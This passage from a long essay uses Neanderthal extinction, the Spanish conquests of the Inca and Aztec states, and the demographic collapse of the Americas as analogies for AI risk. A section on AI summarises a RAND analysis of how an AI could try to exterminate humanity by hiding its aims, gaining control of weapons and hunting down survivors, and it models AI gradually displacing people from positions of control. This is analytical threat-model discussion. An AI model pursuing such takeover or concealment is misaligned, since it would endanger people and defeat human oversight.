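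Unlike the first decline, the second happened when *Homo sapiens* was in Europe. Neanderthal bands that might once have moved back into empty valleys may have found *Homo sapiens* living there. The evidence is too weak to prove this, because mitochondrial DNA follows only the female line and the dates of the decline have wide margins of error. The causes may also have differed between regions. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (Shao, Klein and colleagues, 2025) simulated Spain and Portugal and found that a severe cold spell had probably reduced the Neanderthals there to refuges near the coast before *Homo sapiens* arrived.

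Most specialists do put small numbers first. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 respondents, most of them academic researchers, how much each of a list of factors had contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance, on a scale from 0 to 6. Averaged by type, the answers were:

| Type of factor | Average score |
|---|---|
| Demography | 3.41 |
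| Environment (climate and epidemics) | 3.08 |
| Competition with *Homo sapiens* | 2.40 |

Population size alone scored 4.44, far higher than any other single factor. A cognitive advantage of *Homo sapiens* scored only 2.19, below its social advantages at 3.19. The survey is limited because fewer than a third of the researchers invited by email replied, one of the organisers had himself proposed the small-numbers theory, and opinions may have changed since the genetic discoveries of 2026. Still, anyone who cites the Neanderthals to show what greater intelligence does to a rival is relying on one of the explanations specialists find least convincing.

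### Absorption through interbreeding

The Neanderthals could also have disappeared by having children with the newcomers. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, assumed that small parties of *Homo sapiens* joined Neanderthal tribes every 50 to 150 years and interbred with them. If newcomers make up a fraction χ of the adults of childbearing age after each arrival, and everyone has equally many children, the share of Neanderthal ancestry left after j arrivals is

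(1 − χ)^j

If 2 in 30 adults are newcomers at each arrival, Neanderthal ancestry falls to 0.5% after 77 arrivals, which takes about 11,500 years if arrivals are 150 years apart. Amadei and colleagues calculate that newcomer fractions between 0.8% and 8% would dilute Neanderthal ancestry this much in 10,000 to 30,000 years.

A simpler version of the sum uses a steady inflow in every generation. With generations of 25 years, 400 of them make 10,000 years, and the share of the original ancestry that remains is:

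| Inflow per generation | After 200 generations | After 400 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 36.7% | 13.5% |
| 1% | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |

People in such a population might never notice any change. At a rate of 1% per generation, a band of 50 takes in one outsider every other generation, and after 10,000 years almost none of its original ancestry is left. Halving the rate leaves more than seven times as much of that ancestry.

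The 1.8% figure is close to the roughly 2% of Neanderthal DNA that people outside Africa carry today only by coincidence. In the calculation, *Homo sapiens* genes slowly enter Neanderthal tribes over thousands of years. The DNA in living people passed from Neanderthals into an expanding *Homo sapiens* population, mostly, it seems, in one fairly short period. According to *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (2024), people from two of the five sites with *Homo sapiens* genomes more than 40,000 years old probably got all their Neanderthal DNA from a single episode of mixing. People from the other three had additional, more recent Neanderthal ancestors. *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (2026) describes the total share of Neanderthal DNA as stable over the past 40,000 years.

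DNA from late Neanderthals is the most direct test of dilution, and it does not fit that explanation. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues count 16 Neanderthals from the past 50,000 years whose nuclear DNA has been read, and none has any recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry. Yet all 13 *Homo sapiens* genomes from Eurasia more than 40,000 years old contain Neanderthal DNA. Four of those people had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back, so the most recently mixed of them may have had a Neanderthal great-great-grandparent. If dilution had been under way across Europe, some of these 29 people should have had roughly half their ancestry from each group.

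Amadei and colleagues acknowledge that some Neanderthal genomes seem to conflict with their model. They suggest that mixing was uneven and that the last recognisable Neanderthals came from isolated tribes that had not mixed. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because it could explain away any unmixed Neanderthal. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues offer several other reasons for the imbalance. For example, mixed couples may have raised their children mainly in *Homo sapiens* groups. In that case, interbreeding could still have harmed the Neanderthals, because they would have lost those children when they already had too few births.

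In an earlier encounter, Neanderthals may have absorbed *Homo sapiens*. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* (2026) reports that Neanderthals in Siberia had inherited DNA from relatives of early *Homo sapiens* who mixed with their ancestors about 200,000 years ago. A 2026 preprint called *Hypothesis* puts the contribution at about 5% of Neanderthal ancestry and proposes that it came from an expansion out of Africa about 300,000 years ago. If so, these migrants disappeared into the resident population, and neither being newcomers nor belonging to the species that eventually prevailed guaranteed their success.

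### Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis*

The Denisovans, a sister group of the Neanderthals, also disappeared after *Homo sapiens* left Africa. Researchers identified them in 2010 from DNA found in Denisova Cave in Siberia. Denisovans and Neanderthals shared an ancestral population between about 500,000 and 600,000 years ago, and they later interbred. Denisovans also interbred with *Homo sapiens*, and people in Oceania still carry their DNA. Like the Neanderthals, they went through a long decline in effective population and never recovered. They are another example of interbreeding, but their fossils are so scarce that nobody knows when or how the last of them died, and there is very little evidence about why they disappeared.

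*Homo floresiensis* was a very small hominin that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. According to *Early evolution of small body size in Homo floresiensis*, its ancestors reached the island between 1.27 and 1 million years ago, perhaps by drifting there on debris after a tsunami. They shrank within about 300,000 years and then changed little in size. The best-known skeleton, from Liang Bua cave, is about 60,000 years old. By then, rainfall around the cave had apparently been declining for thousands of years, which would have reduced the island's water and game. Drought is therefore a plausible cause of the extinction, and no known site shows *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo sapiens* living side by side. But *Homo sapiens* was spreading through the region at roughly this time, so the dates do not rule it out as a cause.

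*Homo floresiensis* also shows that a species can survive for a long time with limited abilities. Researchers once thought that it hunted large animals and used fire. *Taphonomic analysis at Liang Bua reveals the behavioral and technological capabilities* (2026) finds that it probably scavenged what Komodo dragons left on carcasses, and that the cave layers from its time show no sign of fire. Its lineage still lasted around a million years on one island, far longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed.

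### What carries over to people and AI

The most obvious difference today is that there are more than eight billion people, over 100,000 times the highest estimate for the Neanderthals, and they live on every continent. Chance alone will not remove them. Divided into groups of 50, they would form about 160 million bands. If the results of Kolodny and Feldman's model are scaled up in proportion, even an unusually quick replacement by luck would take close to a billion years, assuming every territory changes hands once a generation.

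Large numbers also protect people from deliberate attack. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the policy research institute RAND, describes his team's attempt to work out how an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, diseases or changes to the climate. The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if every nuclear warhead were fired. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, over ten times the largest estimate of the Neanderthal population. Vermeer thinks a few thousand would be enough for humanity to recover.

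The research on small populations gives a reason to be less confident about that last step, because births depend on how many people can reach each other. If one person in 10,000 survived, a city of a million would be left with 100. With A at 301, the Allee formula gives those 100 people one birth per woman about every 12 years. Survivors could use roads, vehicles and perhaps radios to find each other, so the danger would be greatest if something kept them apart. Vermeer's team similarly thought that an AI could probably combine several diseases to kill nearly everyone, but that it would then have to hunt down the communities that had isolated themselves. They also found that a few hundred million tonnes of certain powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable.

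Vermeer thinks none of these attacks could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim at extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep running once nobody was left to maintain it. A Neanderthal band could die out because of a hard winter and two deaths in childbirth, but human extinction would take something enormous and probably deliberate. The fact that small populations die out easily is therefore no reason to expect human extinction.

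Persistently low birth rates could shrink even a huge population without anyone being killed, but slowly enough that people would have centuries to change course. Suppose people came to prefer the company of AI to having families, and women had 1.5 children on average, when about 2.1 are needed to keep the population steady. Each generation would be about 30% smaller than the one before, so eight billion people would become 8,000 after about 40 generations, or 1,200 years.

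The endless supply of newcomers in Kolodny and Feldman's model does carry over to AI. The model's migrants are rare, and nearly all of them fail. AI systems can arrive in as many copies as there are computers to run them, and deleting all the copies in one place does not stop more from coming. They could fill jobs, management posts and board seats as these fall vacant. If each position came free every five years, AI systems took one in ten of those that people left, and people never won any back, people would hold only 12% of the positions after 20 rounds, or a century. The AI systems would only have to be as good as people at the work and always available.

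In the model, a random draw decides who gets each territory, whereas employers and voters decide who fills positions. People can also create new positions, and governments could reserve some for people. A Neanderthal band that lost its territory lost its food, while people who lose their positions may still own property or receive support. The mechanism could still disempower people without a fight or any single decision to hand over control.

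### Merging with AI

Some people hope for a form of absorption. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that people will merge with AI, and others take comfort in the idea that humanity would live on in the machines it made. On this view, people have no more reason to fear replacement than did the Neanderthals who have living descendants.

The Neanderthal case gives these hopes little support. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* could interbreed because their lineages had separated only about 500,000 to 600,000 years earlier. A mixed child got half its DNA from each parent and passed on some of both, so Neanderthal DNA survived without anybody deciding to keep it. A person and an AI cannot have a child, so any merger would have to work in some other way. The survival of Neanderthal DNA is no evidence that such a merger would preserve people.

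People could merge with AI through brain implants, but implants are not hereditary, so each generation would need new ones. A greater difficulty is that the AI can improve much faster than the brain. Suppose each does half of a person's thinking at first, and the AI's contribution doubles every two years relative to the brain's. After 20 years, the brain would be doing about 0.1% of the thinking. This is the same dilution calculation as before, over decades instead of millennia. The person might still choose the goals and leave the AI to pursue them, but that works only if people can keep control of a much more capable AI, which is the problem that merging was meant to avoid.

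People who speak of living on in AI may instead have culture in mind. Language models learn from human writing, so they inherit something from people, although the human share could shrink as they learn more from each other's output. Conquered peoples have also left cultural traces. The English words "tomato", "chocolate" and "avocado" come from Nahuatl, but this didn't help the people of Tenochtitlan. Copying a person's whole mind into a computer, if it ever became possible, would preserve much more. But it would be a way for particular people to survive, and nothing like it happened to any Neanderthal.

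Whether absorption counts as survival depends on what is supposed to survive. There is far more Neanderthal DNA now than when Neanderthals were alive. It makes up two per cent of the DNA of between six and seven billion people, which adds up to the DNA of more than 100 million Neanderthals, and there were probably never more than 70,000 of them alive at once. But if survival means being able to decide their own future, Neanderthals did not survive, because none are left to do so.

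## How small Spanish forces brought down the Inca and Aztec states

People on every side left accounts of the Spanish conquests, often in petitions asking the crown for rewards, whereas the Neanderthals left no account of their disappearance. The conquests come up in arguments about AI because a few hundred Spaniards seem to have overthrown states of millions, so it matters how much the Spaniards did themselves.

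### From civil war to the fall of Vilcabamba

The Inca emperor Huayna Capac died between 1524 and 1528, probably in an epidemic. His son Huascar succeeded him in the capital, Cuzco. Sheppard's *The Inca Civil War* recounts that another son, Atahualpa, had been on campaign with the emperor in what is now Ecuador and stayed in the northern city of Quito. The brothers were soon at war, and by late 1532 Atahualpa's generals had defeated Huascar and captured him near Cuzco.

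Francisco Pizarro reached the coast of Ecuador in 1531, during this war, and waited there for reinforcements, which brought his force to 260 men, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire*. After founding a settlement on the coast of Peru, he went inland with 168 men, 62 of them on horseback, to find Atahualpa at the highland town of Cajamarca.

*Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* (Covey 2019) describes what followed as the betrayal of peace talks, not a battle. Pizarro's horsemen visited Atahualpa's camp outside the town with gifts and an offer to fight his enemies. Atahualpa gave them maize beer, which to the Incas made them his subjects, and agreed to meet Pizarro the next day, 16 November. He came in a litter, with attendants who sang and cleared the road ahead of him. A few carried slings, but his veteran soldiers were not among them. The Spaniards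 had put their cannon on a platform in the main square and were hiding in the buildings around it. A friar spoke to Atahualpa about Christianity, Atahualpa rejected the friar's holy book, and Pizarro gave the signal to attack. The Spaniards killed thousands, lost no men and took Atahualpa prisoner.

Atahualpa agreed to fill a large room with gold and two more with silver in exchange for his freedom. While he was captive, his men killed Huascar. Once the Spaniards had the treasure, they accused Atahualpa of plotting an attack, tried him hastily on little evidence, and executed him in July 1533. Pizarro immediately chose another Inca prince, Tupac Huallpa, as emperor and set out with him for Cuzco.

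Tupac Huallpa died on the way to Cuzco. Near the city, Manco Inca, another son of Huayna Capac, joined the Spaniards, and he entered Cuzco with them in November. Manco wanted to expel Atahualpa's northern army, which had been occupying the city. By 1534 he and the Spaniards had driven what remained of that army back towards Quito.

Manco turned on his Spanish allies in 1536, after Pizarro's brothers imprisoned him and extorted gold from him. His armies besieged Cuzco, where about 200 Spaniards and thousands of their Andean allies held out for ten months. Manco's armies also defeated five columns sent to relieve the city and besieged Lima, the new Spanish capital, but they captured neither city. In 1537 Manco retreated to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains beyond Cuzco, where he and then three of his sons ruled an independent state. The Spanish captured and executed the last of them, Tupac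 Amaru, in 1572, forty years after Cajamarca.

### Seizing the ruler

The Spaniards had good reason to think a royal hostage would be valuable. They knew ballads about knights who held noble prisoners for ransom, and Covey points to two recent examples in Europe. Spanish forces had captured King Francis I of France in 1525, and Pope Clement VII had surrendered to the Spanish king's troops in 1527. Both made large payments and political concessions before they went free. Cortés had also held the Aztec emperor Moctezuma hostage in Mexico.

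At Cajamarca, holding Atahualpa hostage kept Pizarro's 168 men alive in the middle of a hostile empire. Atahualpa held court and gave orders as before, and his armies did not attack. In March 1533 Pizarro's brother Hernando took a small party to Hatun Xauxa, an Inca centre in the central highlands where Chalcuchima, one of Atahualpa's leading generals, was based with his troops. The Spaniards thought they saw 100,000 people in its main square. Chalcuchima resisted going to Cajamarca, but within a few days he left with them (Perales Munguía 2016, *Periplos europeos tempranos y fiestas andinas*). He too became a prisoner, so the Spaniards had removed a general from his army without a fight.

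The eight months between the capture and the execution also gave Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, time to arrive with more men. By August 1533, between 300 and 500 Spaniards were marching to Cuzco.

Capturing Atahualpa did not give Pizarro control of the empire. He had learned on the way to Cajamarca that Huascar was the recognised ruler, so he knew that his captive led only one side in a civil war. After Atahualpa and his brother Huascar died, Pizarro could offer the empty throne to princes who needed his help. This worked only while the new emperor cooperated. When Emperor Manco rebelled, he used the authority through which Pizarro had hoped to rule to raise armies against the Spaniards from Cuzco to Lima.

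### Local allies

The Incas were a small minority in their own empire. The blogger Matt Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*, puts them at about 100,000 in a population of 8 to 10 million. Most of the others belonged to peoples the Incas had conquered within the previous century or so, and some of those peoples had recent reasons to want revenge.

The Cañari, who lived in what is now Ecuador, had supported Huascar, and Atahualpa had punished them brutally for it. *Re-Visualizing History* (Mikecz, 2026) reports that when the Spaniards landed, a Cañari delegation travelled to the coast to meet them. Atahualpa had also taken reprisals against the Chachapoya, who lived on the forested eastern edge of the Andes.

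*Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España* (Bravo Guerreira, 2003) traces the Cañari and Chachapoya alliances with the Spanish through the Spanish chronicles. One of Pizarro's soldiers remembered only about fifty Cañari and Chachapoya joining the Spaniards as they entered Cuzco. A few years later, 3,000 Indigenous warriors were fighting beside the Spanish captain Alonso de Alvarado in the Chachapoya region. In 1536, when Manco called on all the empire's former subjects to rise, a Chachapoya chief named Guaman captured his envoy and killed the envoy's party, while Alvarado marched to relieve Cuzco. Pizarro rewarded Guaman with authority over the Chachapoya lands and Inca property there. The Cañari and Chachapoya living in Cuzco paid no tribute, and in about 1571 some 300 of them still marched with lances in the city's Holy Thursday procession.

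The Spaniards did not always accept such help. Before they reached Cuzco, the chief of Tarama sent two envoys to offer them 300 warriors. Pizarro's captain Hernando de Soto suspected the envoys of treachery, tortured them and sent them home mutilated.

The evidence about the Huanca, who lived in the Mantaro valley around Hatun Xauxa, is harder to judge. In the 1970s the Peruvian historian Waldemar Espinoza argued that they had made a pact with Pizarro because they hated Inca rule. He relied on documents from the 1550s and 1560s in which Huanca lords listed the men and supplies they had provided. Perales Munguía repeats another historian's warning that these lords were asking the crown for rewards and so had reason to exaggerate. He also doubts that the singing and dancing at Hatun Xauxa in March 1533 was a welcome for Hernando Pizarro, as Espinoza believed. Huge feasts were normal at Inca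 ceremonial centres, and Hernando wrote that nobody came out to greet him until he reached the square.

Spanish writers, by contrast, wanted credit for themselves and never said how many other people marched with them to Cuzco. Mikecz therefore estimates the number indirectly, starting with the treasure the Spaniards recorded. They carried at least 17,000 kilograms of gold and silver out of Cajamarca, which would have taken at least 1,000 porters carrying 17 kilograms each. Adding warriors, servants, cooks, other porters and Tupac Huallpa's court, Mikecz estimates that more than 10,000 Andeans, Central Americans and Africans accompanied the Spaniards. Many of them were slaves or servants who had no choice. The total is uncertain, but the treasure porters alone would have outnumbered the Spaniards by at least two to one.

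The Spaniards also depended on local people for food and information. Communities along the route fed them, and when they left Cajamarca, two Inca nobles were already scouting enemy forces 700 kilometres away. Only five or six Spaniards died on the whole march, all in one battle.

### Steel, horses and guns

Guns did little of the damage. The geographer Jared Diamond notes in *The Conquest of the Incas*, an extract from his 1997 book *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, that Pizarro had only a dozen and that they were hard to load and fire. The historian Matthew Restall also gives guns a minor role in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). In a passage reproduced in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), he explains that humidity often ruined the powder and that a gunner was lucky to fire once before he had to use his weapon as a club.

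Both writers think steel mattered far more. Andean clubs could bruise a man in a steel helmet and mail but rarely killed him, while quilted Andean armour could not stop a sword. A Spaniard could fight for hours and kill many people while taking only light wounds. Restall considers the sword more valuable than a horse, a gun and a war dog combined. He quotes the military historian John Guilmartin, who argued that no single factor explains Spanish success in combat, but that the other advantages all depended on how effective these hand weapons were.

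Historians disagree more about horses. In a review of Restall's book, "Heroics of social climbing cowboys" (*Times Higher Education*, 2004), the art historian Samuel Edgerton objected that Restall underrates the mounted lancer, which Edgerton compared to a tank. He wrote that the Incas had no horses and no effective defence against them. Cartwright's *The Siege of Cusco in 1536-7* (2022) calls the cavalry "all but invincible" in that siege.

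Yet Manco's soldiers found defences against cavalry. In Cuzco they barricaded and flooded the streets, dug holes in them and destroyed bridges, which forced the Spaniards to dismount. Elsewhere, Andean armies set traps for horses and chose to fight where riders could not reach them. *Ploughing up the battlefield; Inca warfare, conquest and resilience* (Meddens and Lane, 2022) finds that Andeans adapted their methods quickly, although some basic principles of their warfare took longer to change.

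Guilmartin and other military historians stressed how slowly the Incas learned to fight cavalry. Mikecz counters with the example of the five Spanish relief columns of 1536. Manco's armies wiped out the first four and sent the leader of the fifth fleeing back to Lima. These Spaniards had the same kinds of weapons and horses as the men who had marched to Cuzco so easily three years earlier. John Hemming, who wrote the standard history of the conquest in 1970, thought that the steep terrain had cancelled out those advantages. But Mikecz points out that the Incas caught some of the columns on the same roads that Pizarro had used. He attributes the different outcome to the local people. In 1533 they had supplied Pizarro with food and information, but by 1536 many had turned against the Spaniards, who no longer knew what lay ahead of them.

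The comparison is persuasive but imperfect, because the relief columns were much smaller than Pizarro's expedition, the Incas had had three years to study horses, and Manco had united people who had recently been fighting each other. The siege of Cuzco also shows how effective Spanish weapons could be, since 200 Spaniards and their allies survived there against a far larger army. Both results fit Restall's account, in which steel weapons repeatedly kept Spaniards alive until allies could rescue them but did not win the wars by themselves.

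### Ships, information and experience

The Spaniards could also replace their losses by sea. Reinforcements reached Pizarro before Cajamarca and again before the march to Cuzco, and during Manco's revolt they came from across the Americas. The Incas could not attack the ports these men sailed from. A defeated expedition could withdraw to the coast and another could try later, so the Incas had to defeat every one.

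Restall writes that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones, so judging the conquistadors' chances from Cortés and Pizarro alone would overstate them. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado, a veteran of the war in Mexico, sailed from Guatemala to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. Many of his people froze to death crossing the Andes, and he then found that Almagro had got there first. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight works on the conquests, draws this episode from a recent book on Alvarado.

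The Spaniards also knew more about the Incas than the Incas knew about them. Pizarro had visited the coast four years earlier and had interpreters. Coastal lords and Inca messengers told him about the civil war. Atahualpa knew that the strangers had robbed and killed people on their way to him, and at Cajamarca he demanded compensation. But he treated them as new subjects to be impressed. SMU's *New look at Pizarro’s conquest of Inca reveals foot soldiers were awed* describes research by the art historian Adam Herring on how the Incas used buildings, textiles and metalwork to display their power. The display awed the Spaniards but did not stop them from attacking.

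Atahualpa had not heard how Cortés captured Moctezuma thirteen years before. Diamond attributes the Spaniards' advantage in knowledge partly to writing, which spread news of the conquests among Europeans. Pizarro could not read, but he had spent some thirty years in the Americas among men who had heard about the conquests or taken part in them. Spaniards had been conquering islands in the Atlantic and the Caribbean since the fifteenth century, and they had learned to look for the local ruler and that ruler's enemies. The Incas were also experienced conquerors, but they had not dealt with Spaniards before. Manco, who had spent more than two years among the Spaniards by 1536, was much harder to surprise.

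### The Aztec war

Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards. That September they fought the people of Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans then joined them. They contributed tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, refuge and knowledge of the country, according to David Carballo's *Native conquistadors* (2021). In November Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with Tlaxcalan support and soon took Moctezuma prisoner.

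Holding the emperor did not keep the Spaniards safe for long. In May 1520, while Cortés was away defeating a rival Spanish force and recruiting its men, the troops he had left in the city massacred Aztecs at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned with more than 1,000 Spaniards and about 2,000 Tlaxcalans, but the Aztecs had stopped obeying Moctezuma, who died in the fighting or at Spanish hands. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards fled under attack along a causeway. Cortés reported losing 150 Spaniards and 2,000 allies. Bernal Díaz, one of his soldiers, later put the Spanish dead at more than 860 over several days.

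The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala. Over the following months other cities joined them, including much of Texcoco, one of the three partners in the Aztec alliance. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan. Porters carried thirteen small warships in pieces over the mountains to the lake around the city. In 1521 about 1,000 Spaniards and a vast Indigenous army besieged the city and took it.

The forces on the Spanish side at the main events in the two wars were:

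| Event | Spaniards | Allies, porters and others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight from Tenochtitlan, 1520 | Over 1,000 | A few thousand | Driven out with heavy losses |
| Siege of Tenochtitlan, 1521 | About 1,000 | 80,000–200,000 | Took the city |
| Cajamarca, 1532 | 168 | Unknown, probably few | Captured Atahualpa |
| March to Cuzco, 1533 | 300–500 | Probably over 10,000 | Reached the city; five or six Spaniards died |
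| Siege of Cuzco, 1536–37 | About 200 | Thousands | Held the city |

Cortés had roughly as many Spaniards when he lost Tenochtitlan in 1520 as when he took it. By the time he took it, he had more allies, smallpox had weakened the defenders, and his ships gave him control of the lake. The earlier defeat shows that 1,000 men with steel and horses were not enough. At Cajamarca, the only event in the table where a small Spanish force succeeded more or less alone, the Spaniards ambushed people who had come for a meeting.

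The Tlaxcalans could not easily have foreseen the consequences of helping the Spaniards. Carballo explains that the Aztecs and other Mexican powers usually took tribute from the cities they defeated but left their politics and religion alone. Spain, however, was beginning to govern its conquests directly. Joining Cortés to replace one distant overlord with another, or to gain power, was a reasonable choice given the kind of conquest people knew. Tlaxcala received some reward for its help, and for the rest of the century it pressed its claim to partial self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic". There was no common Indigenous side for its people to betray, although a later myth cast them as traitors. According to Restall, many Indigenous people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards had a secondary role.

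### What did most of the work

The most widely read account is Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, which uses Cajamarca to illustrate the Europeans' immediate advantages: steel, guns, horses, infectious diseases, ships, centralised states and writing. Diamond traces these advantages to geography. Eurasia had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, and crops and inventions spread easily across it between east and west.

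Covey objects that Diamond turns the capture of Atahualpa into a world-changing battle, although the Spaniards there knew they had neither won a decisive battle nor conquered an empire. This is a good criticism of the example, because an ambush on an unarmed procession is weak evidence of how the two armies would have fared in open battle. But it does not refute Diamond's larger argument, which is meant to explain why Spaniards sailed to Peru and no Incas sailed to Spain. Local allies cannot explain that, although the history of farming cannot explain local decisions such as the Chachapoya's rejection of Manco.

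Restall attributes the expeditions' victories mainly to disease, native disunity and steel. He thinks Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed if any one of these had been missing. For Peru, Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* similarly lists the Inca civil war, local alliances, technology and disease.

Since the 1990s, many historians have put more weight on the Indigenous participants. Their approach, known as the New Conquest History, draws heavily on documents in Indigenous languages. Dyck argues that the old question of how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires is misleading, since the forces that did so were neither small nor mostly Spanish. Restall now thinks even the phrase "native allies" is too centred on the Spaniards, because local leaders often started the alliances for their own purposes.

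Scholars now broadly agree that Indigenous people did much of the fighting and most of the carrying, feeding and scouting, but they still dispute how much credit the Spaniards deserve. The historian Fernando Cervantes wrote in 2021 that the conquistadors had transformed Europe's idea of the world "more or less through their own agency". Dyck replies that they could not have done it without their allies, guides, interpreters and slaves. Perales Munguía warns against the opposite simplification of treating whole peoples, such as the Huanca, as if each had been united in choosing a side.

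Historians also differ over how decisive the conquest seemed at the time. Mumford (2022), reviewing Covey's *Inca Apocalypse*, notes that historians of the New Conquest History have found Indigenous people who did not regard the change of rulers as a turning point. Covey finds many Andeans and Spaniards who did, if not at once then within a few decades.

Indigenous allies did most of the fighting against the Aztecs, but they probably could not have won without the Spaniards. Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades without defeating them. The Spaniards probably needed Tlaxcala too, since Cortés had already been driven out of Tenochtitlan despite having more than 1,000 Spaniards with him.

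## Epidemics, forced labour and the population collapse in the Americas

Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan before the city fell in 1521, and an epidemic may have set off the Inca civil war, so disease explains part of the Spanish victories. But most of the deaths came later, under Spanish rule. Peru's Indigenous population was still falling a century after Pizarro captured Atahualpa. Historians disagree about how much of the population collapse to blame on disease.

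### How a new disease spreads

A person with smallpox or measles dies or recovers within weeks, and survivors are usually immune for life, so the infection persists only if it keeps reaching people who have not had it. In *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650* (1993), the geographer Linda Newson cites estimates that measles needs a population of 200,000 to 500,000 to persist, because too few babies are born in a smaller one. In Europe these were mostly childhood diseases that most adults had already survived, but before contact nobody in the Americas had caught them.

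Suppose that each patient would infect four other people if nobody was immune. Where three-quarters of the population is immune, a patient infects only one person on average, and the disease cannot take off. Where nobody is immune, the epidemic grows until it runs short of people to infect. If everyone mixes freely, the share of the population that eventually catches it, z, satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−4z)

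which gives 98%. If half the population had been immune, the same disease would have infected only about 40%.

Real populations do not mix so freely. Newson reports a theory that diseases spread easily across central Mexico, while mountains slowed them in the Andes. Enemy groups with empty land between them were also less likely to infect each other than friendly groups that traded, feasted together and visited each other's sick.

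When an epidemic sickens most adults in the same few weeks, rather than only children, few people are left to fetch water, cook and bring in the harvest. Some patients who would have recovered die of thirst or hunger, and a missed planting or harvest brings famine months later. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) lists lack of nursing and crop failure among the reasons the epidemics were so deadly. Births also fell. Newson points out that the epidemics killed many women of childbearing age, and that widowed people in small communities could take years to find new partners, if custom let them remarry at all.

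The usual explanation is that Indigenous people had "no immunity", but the historian of medicine David S. Jones objects that this phrase covers several different things. Indigenous people may have lacked protective genes or the antibodies that Europeans acquired in childhood, or hunger, exhaustion and stress under colonial rule may have weakened them. Koch and colleagues find no evidence that genetic differences made the diseases more severe. Antibodies certainly mattered, but the survivors of an epidemic had them, whereas hunger and exhaustion could continue for as long as the Spaniards' demands did.

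### How many people there were

Nobody counted the population of the Americas before Europeans arrived. Scholars work backwards from colonial censuses and tax records, or estimate how many people the fields could feed and how many lived in the houses archaeologists find. Koch and colleagues collected 119 published estimates for seven regions and added them together in every possible combination. Their central result was 60.5 million people in 1492, and half of the combinations fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million. They compared this with about 6 million in 1600, a loss of 90%.

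They included every estimate without judging its quality, so their total summarises scholarly opinion rather than providing a new measurement. They also describe the difference, 54.5 million, as the number of people who died, but it is the net fall in population. The two differ because children were born throughout the century, and because many people who would have replaced the dead were never born.

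The percentage depends on the starting figure. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber proposed 8.4 million in 1939, and Ángel Rosenblat 13.4 million in 1954. Henry Dobyns, who thought earlier scholars had underestimated epidemics, proposed 90 to 112.5 million in 1966. William Denevan reviewed regional studies in 1992 and arrived at 53.9 million. If 6 million people remained in 1600, these estimates imply very different losses:

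| Estimate | People in 1492 | Loss by 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| Kroeber | 8.4 million | 29% |
| Rosenblat | 13.4 million | 55% |
| Denevan | 53.9 million | 89% |
| Koch and colleagues | 60.5 million | 90% |
| Dobyns | 90–112.5 million | 93–95% |

Newson wrote in 1993 that most researchers considered the lowest estimates of the starting population untenable and that few accepted the highest. The percentage lost changes little between those extremes. Even a starting population of 40 million implies a loss of 85%.

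The standard study for Peru is *Demographic Collapse* (1982) by the historian Noble David Cook, which compared results from archaeology, farming capacity, disease mortality and census projections. Koch and colleagues give his estimate as 9 million people in 1520, within a range of 3.3 to 14.2 million, and about 670,000 in 1620, a loss of 93%. The Peruvian central bank's *Compendio de Historia Económica* stresses that 3.3 million was Cook's lowest figure. Starting from there, the loss would be 80%.

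The range is wide because small differences in the assumed rate of decline add up over decades. In CIDRAP's 2026 news report *Telltale DNA*, the archaeologist Alan Covey says that colonial census data show the population halving in about 30 years. A district with a million people in 1570 would have had 3.2 million in 1520 if it had shrunk at that rate, and 7.7 million if it had shrunk by 4% a year. No census from those fifty years can show which figure is right.

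### What it takes to lose nine people in ten

No single epidemic has to kill 90% of a population for it to fall that far. If four epidemics each kill 44%, the share left is

0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 ≈ 0.10

Koch and colleagues make a similar calculation with eight diseases that each kill 30% of those still alive, which leaves about 6% of the original population. The Black Death killed 30–50% of Europeans in a few years, but it was a single disease. Smallpox, measles, influenza, typhus and others reached the Americas one after another.

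The demographer Massimo Livi Bacci (2003), in *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe*, shows why such sums can mislead. If the same disease returns, it finds most of the survivors immune. He imagines smallpox infecting all 1,000 members of a population and killing half. When it comes back ten years later, it can infect only the children born since, who make up about a third of the population, so it kills a sixth. The table compares his results with a sequence of entirely new diseases:

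| Epidemics | New disease each time, kills 50% | Same disease, kills 50% of those infected | Same disease, kills 30% of those infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 700 |
| 2 | 250 | 417 | 630 |
| 4 | 63 | 290 | 510 |
| 6 | 16 | 202 | 415 |

So even six waves of very deadly smallpox would not produce a 90% loss. Several different diseases could, if each spread almost everywhere.

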